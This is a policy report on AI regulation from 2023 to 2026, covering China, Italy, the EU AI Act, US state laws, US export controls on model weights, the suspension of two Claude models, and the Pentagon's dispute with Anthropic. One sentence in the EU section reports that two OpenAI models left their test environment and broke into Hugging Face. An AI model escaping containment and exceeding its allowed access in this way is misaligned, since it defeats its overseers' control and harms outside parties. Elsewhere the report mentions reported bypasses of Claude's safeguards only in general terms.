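The duty of accuracy mattered most to developers. No language model can guarantee true output, so every provider would have breached the draft. The final version requires providers to make an effort to be accurate, which they can demonstrate. It also narrowed the filing duty and exempted uses that never reach the public, which reduced the number of firms and products covered.

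Some of the other changes are smaller than they look. In Chinese, the draft's sentence on scope can be read as covering research and development only when they lead to a public service. On that reading, the final text only made the exemption explicit. The draft's identity clause cited the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force. The July text also added duties, including the report to the authorities, and required officials to take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese law.

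Officials then applied this milder text to a growing number of products. A service that could sway public opinion has to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. Developers whose apps only call a filed model register with the local office instead, and an app must display the model's name and number. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had filed and another 955 apps had registered, according to the regulator's notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These figures leave out refusals and developers who never applied, so they show how widely the system applies but not how strict it is.

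The regulator also takes products down. The first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number of services and apps on the registers in October, so many products were probably unregistered, although some of the 14,000 may have broken other rules. Separate measures for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. China narrowed its draft rules in 2023 but has since expanded both its rules and its enforcement.

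### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It acted under an existing law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access to the service in Italy.

The authority soon said what would end the suspension. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to:

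- publish a clear notice of how it used personal data, and show it to Italians before they signed up
- ask users to declare their age
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, correct or erase false statements about themselves and object to the use of their data

OpenAI also had to run a publicity campaign by 15 May and introduce real age checks by 30 September. It reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that some of the new information also went to users outside Europe. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the changes included a form that let any European keep their chats out of the training data.

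The authority took another 20 months to decide on a penalty. It sent OpenAI formal objections in January 2024 and announced a €15 million fine that December, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. Its decision alleged that OpenAI had lacked a legal basis for training, failed to report a data breach, had no system for verifying ages and never launched the publicity campaign. If the last allegation is true, OpenAI met the conditions for reopening the service but failed to meet at least one of those due later.

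A judge suspended the fine that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had imposed on OpenAI in March 2025, and Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the reasoning. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European base leads cross-border cases. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that base in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. The Garante argued that it could still decide on the older breaches, but the court held that a pending case passes to the new lead authority. Other national authorities had already sent their files to Ireland.

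The Irish regulator can still pursue the allegations. The Garante has taken the text off its website, temporarily according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The subtitle of Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". OpenAI lost its Italian users under the emergency order and changed the product within a month, while the fine has so far cost it only legal fees.

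### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Parliament and the member states added them before the law was adopted. Since 2 August 2025, developers of such models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale by 2 August 2025 into compliance.

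For the first year, nobody could fine a developer for ignoring these duties. The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office could begin to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

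The office used its mildest power three weeks later. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. The requests appear to be the only enforcement step the office had made public by early December, and there was no report of a fine.

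The EU AI Office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

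Legislators postponed the duties for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms a safety part of a machine. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first relevant standard appeared in October 2026, according to European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note on the law's timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties once standards were ready, with final dates as a backstop. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, made those final dates the fixed ones:

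| Type of system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament approved the amendment in mid-June 2026, and the Council gave its final agreement on 29 June, five weeks before the first duties would have applied (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment also added to the Act a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

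Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had gained time but left the real fault, excessive demands on high-risk systems, in place. The European Parliament also described the law as largely unchanged, but approvingly, stressing in its press release *AI Act* (2026) that the main provisions survived. A company that thought the duties impossible in 2026 will face nearly the same ones in 2027, so the delay could lead to another, particularly if the remaining standards are late. National governments were also slow. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

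### California and New York

States have passed the main US laws on the most powerful AI models. California's legislature passed the first important bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describe the amended version.

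| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing, and some models distilled from these | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Firms with the main duties | Every developer of such a model | Revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training such models | Revenue above $500 million |
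| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Forbidden | No ban | Forbidden | No ban |
| Other main duties | Safety plan, yearly outside audit, means of shutting the model down | Published safety framework | Safety plan, published with redactions | Published safety framework, registration |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
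| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | None | January 2026 | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

Before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its sponsors had already weakened it. In August 2024 they dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Newsom objected instead that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he wrote could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove as dangerous. SB 53 did not address that objection, since it kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserved its main duties for companies with large revenues. A new laboratory that spends $300 million on one model and has no revenue would have had every duty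 under SB 1047, but under SB 53 it only has to publish basic information about the model, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

In one respect SB 53 covers more than SB 1047, because it has no condition that training cost more than $100 million. If a developer rents H100 chips at $2 an hour and gets 40% of their peak speed, each chip performs about 400 trillion operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations take some 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million. At $1.40 an hour, the same training run would cost $98 million and fall outside SB 1047, but the model would still be a frontier model under SB 53. The cost condition would have exempted more models each year as computing became cheaper.

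Between SB 1047 and SB 53, California's maximum fine changed much more than the thresholds did. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $100 million over a model that cost $1 billion to train, if the violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat. SB 53's maximum is $1 million. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. For a developer that large, California's fine matters mainly because of the bad publicity.

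New York's amendments cut both fines by 90% and dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, but they made part of the law stricter by lowering the threshold for a disaster from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, so a company that operates in both New York and California will usually have to notify New York first.

There is little enforcement to judge yet. California's incident reports are confidential, and the state will not publish its first anonymised summary before 2027, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies have reported anything. New York has also exempted its reports from its public records law. The state's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its register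 on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

### Colorado and the attempts to override the states

Colorado's 2024 law is broader than either state's. It covers AI of any size that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and requires developers and users to take reasonable care against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. They could not agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026 without altering the duties. In 2026 they turned to replacing it with a narrower law. The delay gave opponents more time to seek changes, as a delay could in Europe.

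Federal politicians have tried to stop state AI laws altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate first softened the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband funds from states with those laws. His administration later imposed its own limits on particular models.

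An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, neither of which the President controls. The order may still have discouraged some legislators, but Illinois enacted a law on frontier models seven months later, in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and describes all of them as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None includes the ban on releasing a dangerous model that SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act contained.

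## US government limits on AI models, 2025–2026

State laws regulate how AI developers prepare a model for release. The federal government has tried to control who may receive or use a model, first through a published rule that it never enforced, and then through orders and requests to individual companies, which took effect immediately.

### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first US export control on model weights. BIS added them to the government's control list under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California's vetoed 2024 bill and the law that replaced it.

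BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. Published material is outside American export rules, so a licence requirement for such models would have had little legal basis. As with the 2015 proposal on hacking tools, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a data centre in India, but it could have posted the same file online for everyone. Few companies would have done that with their best models, because it would have meant giving away their most valuable product.

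The entry also did not cover *hosted access*, the use of a model that stays on its provider's servers. Customers abroad who use a chatbot receive its answers, not the model's weights. Most people use the leading models this way, so even full enforcement would have changed little for them. It would mainly have affected companies that wanted to install closed models in foreign data centres.

BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. The rule that removed it added limits on chips but none on models. By then the government had stopped foreigners from using two models, without relying on a published rule.

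### How a nationality limit shut down two models

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for the general public, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from the US government that cited national security powers and ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic called the letter an "export control directive". Like an is-informed letter, it took effect without any published rule.

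Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers that day, including Americans. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive had not ordered a general shutdown. The company had no quick way to obey it more narrowly. A provider can usually estimate which country a connection comes from, which is how OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, but it cannot tell the user's citizenship from the connection. The directive barred a French student in Boston from using Fable, but not an American tourist in Paris. Export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a passport check alone might have excluded people the law allowed to use the models.

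Business customers made the problem harder, because an American bank that built Fable into its software would have had to know which of its own staff were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider internal controls for checking users' nationality. Few of them probably had such controls on the day of the letter. The ban on foreign employees may also have made it difficult for Anthropic to keep the models running safely for anyone.

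Anthropic went further than the letter required in recalling a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The letter as written already covered most of the world's population, and the company extended the restriction to Americans. It is unclear whether officials foresaw this.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organisations, according to the intelligence firm Stratfor. Four days later, and 18 days after the letter, it lifted the restrictions altogether, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, wrote on 1 July that the department had never explained the controls and that Anthropic still did not know the reason for them. Without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic satisfied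 officials about its safeguards or officials decided that the risk was smaller than they had thought.

### The dispute over the letter

*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) says the government acted because officials had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic also understood this to be the reason, but said that the letter gave no details and that officials had shared their evidence only verbally.

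Anthropic called the reported weakness narrow and said that other public models could already do what it made possible. It said that before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. The company conceded that no developer could make such safeguards perfect and that someone would probably find a broad method one day. It aimed to make each bypass narrow or expensive and to watch for attacks. To help detect them, it kept customers' data for 30 days, which some customers disliked. It argued that if one narrow weakness justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

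That last argument is sound only if the weakness would have been equally harmless in any model. Officials could reply that a bypass matters more in a model that is better at hacking, and Mythos's hacking ability had alarmed them since April. So the dispute depends on whether the bypass gave users anything that weaker models could not. Anthropic says it did not, but it had an interest in saying so, and the government offered no public evidence. Officials had a good reason not to publish a method for defeating safeguards, but that does not explain why they told Anthropic so little when it was best placed to fix the problem.

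Critics objected more to the procedure than to the idea of a recall. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepted that the action might have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it. The think tank, which usually opposes President Trump, distrusted the action because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent process set out in statute.

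### The June order and the August framework

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June 2026, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which appeared to rule out anything like it. The order responded to Anthropic's announcement in April that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its third section told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy) explains that the agencies then had to design a framework through which developers could ask, before a release, whether their model was capable enough to be covered. Developers of models that qualified would share a preview with the government.

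The order also said that nothing in that section authorised a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause rejected an idea Washington had been discussing for weeks, an agency that would approve AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, noted that the order nevertheless created the first thing a mandatory scheme would need, a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous.

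Officials finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The White House showed the document to staff from leading AI companies on 4 August, and unnamed people familiar with it told the press some of its contents.

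Under the White House's AI guidelines, only makers of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would submit them for testing, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, The Wall Street Journal, 2026). The guidelines would probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. Their definition of a covered model was loose enough that a developer and the White House could disagree about whether a particular model qualified.

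Both leading reports said that open-weight models were exempt. Ramkumar wrote of open models from American companies, while Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, wrote of open models generally. The difference matters little for testing, because a voluntary American scheme was unlikely to attract Chinese developers. The exemption is debatable. A government can tell a company to switch off a hosted model, as it did with Fable, but it cannot recall downloaded weights, so testing before release is most valuable for open models. In favor of the exemption, open models were still less capable than the best closed ones, and their developers compete with cheap Chinese alternatives.

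A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that most open-source developers had not seen it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

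### Whether voluntary testing has become a licence

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it gave them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did this at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

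The law did not require OpenAI to have a licence, and the June order had not authorised any. But the company asked officials for approval, waited 12 days and released the models after they agreed. It did this two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models by letter.

Avoiding lost sales does not fully explain why OpenAI waited. If a new model earns the same amount every day, waiting 12 days costs 12 days' revenue for certain, while ignoring the request risks a shutdown like Anthropic's, which cost 18 days' revenue. On those figures, waiting is cheaper only if the chance of a shutdown is more than two in three. OpenAI may have thought it that likely. More probably, it also feared losing customers if a model they had built products on suddenly became unavailable, and damaging its relations with a government that buys its services. Industry executives told the Journal that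 skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone found a safety problem afterwards.

Critics on both the left and right have concluded that the scheme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved its author right to predict a compulsory approval system when Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use the system to favour a friendly company, or give one party's campaign early access to a new model. A company that agrees to a request also has no refusal to challenge in court, whereas encryption exporters in the 1990s had a rule they could sue over, as Daniel Bernstein did.

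The case has weaknesses. Both examples come from a single fortnight in June, before the framework existed, and may show that officials were improvising. A published framework with deadlines could make the process less like a licence, or make it openly a licence. The companies may also benefit from the process. Just Security, a law and policy journal, observed that industries often accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest and suggested asking what power the order gives companies as well as the White House. A large developer that knows the secret standard can plan around it, unlike a new competitor.

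For OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Google, the scheme seems close to a licensing requirement, because each has reason to think that the government will act against a release it dislikes. The scheme does not appear to constrain developers of open-weight models. The government's response to a company that released a powerful closed model without asking would be better evidence, but no such case has yet occurred.

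### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had begun its own dispute with Anthropic months before the June letter. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed.

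On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was thus threatening to treat the company as either a danger or indispensable. The ultimatum is good evidence that the designation began as a bargaining threat, since Hegseth issued it before Anthropic had given its answer. Anthropic refused the demand despite both threats.

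Trump and Hegseth then announced the punishment on social media, about an hour apart, on 27 February. The formal orders were much narrower:

| Measure | Who had to act | What it barred | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Every federal agency | Any use of Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out | Ruled unlawful |
| Hegseth's post | Every company that does business with the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | Ruled unlawful |
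| Order of 3 March under a defence procurement law | The Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors | Supplying Anthropic's products for national security systems | Ruled unlawful |
| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | The Pentagon and its contractors | Using Claude in the Pentagon's information systems | Upheld, with a request for rehearing |

Hegseth's post would have covered a cloud company that sold computing power to both the military and Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this, and asked the court to assume he could not have meant it. But the Pentagon never withdrew the post, and its lawyer would not promise to leave it unenforced. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its FDA work. Several federal agencies cut off access to Claude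 within hours of Trump's post, before the Pentagon issued any formal order.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the supply-chain act must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the two posts and the first formal order on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The defence law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin found that openly insisting on contract terms did not pose that risk.

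The evidence in her court was thin. The government relied on a four-page memo, written after the two posts, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government dropped the claim. The day after Hegseth signed the order, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos, according to news reports.

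On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas applied the supply-chain act, which covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. He reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, that government users had encountered such refusals more than once, and that a dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

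The judges disagreed partly because the two laws differ and partly because they read the same events differently. Lin treated the earlier refusals as a minor problem with the commercial version of Claude, which Anthropic had worked to fix. Katsas thought they showed that the company could limit what the military did with its product. The rulings conflict directly on free speech. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. Lin's contrary finding rests on stronger evidence of motive, since both the memo and Hegseth's post complained about Anthropic's public statements. Katsas has the stronger argument on the narrower point that a military may refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but thought ordinary procurement rules were enough for that.

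The America First Policy Institute, which sided with the Pentagon, objected to her ruling. Its statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), said she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The technology trade group CCIA objected instead to the appeals ruling, arguing in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it widened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of where they stand.

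Together the rulings left Claude barred from the Pentagon's supply chain but not from the rest of the government or from contractors' other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

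## What predicts whether a restriction narrows

The campaign against Anthropic narrowed when officials turned two social media posts into formal orders, and again when a court struck down some of those orders. The table compares it with 21 other restrictions. The day counts run from the first official statement to the first day anyone had to comply. For the TikTok and Australian laws they start at enactment, and for California at the vote on the bill that the governor vetoed. The table leaves out changes that only loosened a rule, such as the 1996 offer on 56-bit encryption.

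| Restriction | Announced scope | Written scope | Enforced scope | Days to first binding effect | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, US, 1993 | Encrypted phones that police can tap | Voluntary standard for federal agencies | Almost nothing | Never | Abandoned |
| Hacking tools, US, 2015 | Nearly all exports of tools and know-how | Most sales exempt | About 170 licence applications a year, by estimate | 2,483 | Narrowed in drafting |
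| Telegram, Russia, 2018 | Whole app | Same | Many other sites, but few Telegram users | A few | Lifted after 26 months |
| Emerging technologies, US, 2018 | 14 categories under study | One kind of satellite-image software | Same | 413 | Narrowed in drafting |
| Chinese apps, India, 2020 | 59 apps | Same | Nearly all | About 1 | Mostly in force |
| TikTok and WeChat orders, US, 2020 | Both apps | Services sold to their owners | Nothing | Never | Courts blocked them |
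| Cryptocurrency mining, China, 2021 | All mining | Same | Most, with a partial return | Some weeks | In force |
| High-risk AI duties, EU, 2021 | Uses such as recruitment | Much the same | Nothing yet | Due after more than six years | Postponed |
| AI chips for China, US, 2022 | Fast AI chips | Chips above two thresholds | Most legal sales, but not redesigned or smuggled chips | 0 | Widened, then partly loosened |
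| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Italian users' data | Same | Whole service in Italy | 0 | Lifted after 29 days, on conditions |
| Generative AI, China, 2023 | All public services | Fewer services, lighter duties | A growing register | About 4 months | Narrowed, then enforced more widely |
| TikTok law, US, 2024 | No TikTok without a clean break from ByteDance | Same | 14 hours offline, then a partial break | 270 | Suspended until a sale |
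| AI safety bill, California, 2024 | Audits, and a ban on releasing dangerous models | Published safety frameworks | Too early to judge | About 16 months | Narrowed in drafting |
| X, Brazil, 2024 | The service and VPN apps | The service | Most users | About 1 | Lifted after 39 days, when X complied |
| AI Diffusion Rule, US, 2025 | Almost the whole world | Same | Nothing | Never | Mostly repealed |
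| H20 letter, US, 2025 | The H20 and similar chips | Same | Sales to China | 0 | Reversed after 96 days |
| Affiliates rule, US, 2025 | Firms that listed companies own | Same | Same, for 42 days | 0 | Suspended |
| Unregistered platforms, Nepal, 2025 | 26 platforms | Same | Same | 0 | Lifted after about 4 days |
| Under-16s' accounts, Australia, 2025 | Accounts on the main platforms | "Reasonable steps" against them | Account holders aged 10 to 15 fell from 52% to 42% | About a year | In force |
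| Anthropic and the Pentagon, US, 2026 | All federal use and military contractors' dealings | Pentagon's supply chain | Pentagon's information systems | 4 | Cut back in drafting and in court |
| Two Claude models, US, 2026 | All foreign nationals | Same | Everyone | 0 | Lifted after 18 days |
| Remote access to chips, US, 2026 | Chinese use of data centres in third countries | Large sites, with exemptions | Too early to judge | 3 | In force |

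Restrictions that took effect quickly mostly lost scope because they were reversed, while slower ones mostly lost it during drafting. Eleven of the 22 restrictions bound someone within a week. In eight of those 11, the text covered what officials had announced, but six of the 11 ended within 100 days. Another seven restrictions took between a few weeks and almost seven years to bind anyone. Drafters cut the scope of four of these seven, and only the TikTok law lost its force within 100 days of starting.

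### Comments and lobbying

Researchers can use comments on draft rules to study who influences regulation. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not. Businesses also had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

Firms also supply most of the detail in comments on proposed rules. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic substances. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated firms wrote the vast majority of the detailed comments, which the agency had to answer to satisfy the courts. The people who stood to benefit from the rules,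 and their organisations, sent only a few general comments.

Changes to a rule's text can be measured more exactly at a later stage of rulemaking. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews significant rules just before agencies publish them, and interest groups can ask to meet its officials. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) covers the 1,526 final rules that OMB reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. For rules that groups had lobbied on, software compared the text the agency sent to OMB with the published text and scored the difference from 0 (identical) to 100 (completely different).

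The average score was 18.4 and the median 11. Each additional meeting that only industry groups attended was associated with 2.3 points more change. Haeder and Yackee's estimate for meetings that only public interest groups attended was larger, at 5.0 points, but not statistically significant. The study therefore cannot show that OMB ignored these groups.

The score counts both added and deleted text, so a rule that became stricter could score as high as one that became weaker. In two rules that Haeder and Yackee describe, the changes favoured the lobbyists. Drug companies lobbied on a rule that affected a common asthma medicine, and one group asked for a delay. The published text gave them another year. After a union of administrative law judges lobbied against a Social Security rule, a mandatory programme became a three-year pilot. But groups lobbied on only 126 of the 1,526 rules, and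 they may pick rules they expect to change. The researchers corrected for this statistically but still called their result an association that may not be causal.

The make-up of a coalition seems to matter as well as its size. Maraam Dwidar found that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisation, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress, who sided disproportionately with business-led groups. The opponents of the 2015 hacking-tools rule were varied, with security companies and civil liberties groups wanting the same changes.

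### Threats that governments do not carry out

The largest record of restrictions that were announced but not always imposed covers economic sanctions. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) lists 1,412 cases. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of them (60%) and only threatened them in 567 (40%). The 40% understates how often governments don't carry out their threats, because the 845 include sanctions imposed without a prior threat. Governments did not impose sanctions in almost half of the cases that involved a threat, according to Game Theory 101's *The TIES Database*, lecture notes on the same data.

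A government that drops a threatened sanction has not necessarily retreated, because the threat may have worked. Morgan and colleagues count 567 cases that stopped at a threat, and in 262 of them (46%) the target gave way at least partly or the two sides settled. That share overstates the threateners' success, because they usually gave something up too in a settlement.

Sanctions are only a loose guide to technology restrictions. Morgan and colleagues include a case only if one government demanded that another change its policy. The affiliates rule, which the United States traded against Chinese measures, fits that description better than a limit on chip speed does. Morgan and colleagues also found their cases through news archives, so they will have missed threats that nobody reported. If most of those threats were never carried out, the true share of empty threats is higher than the share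 they found.

### Missed deadlines

Congress often orders an agency to write a rule by a certain date. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, checked 2,684 such deadlines from 1995 to 2014 and found that agencies met 47.4% of them. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, met between 52% and 66% in each presidential term from 1996 to 2012. The dates come from the agencies' own reports, and about 1,600 other deadlines lacked usable data.

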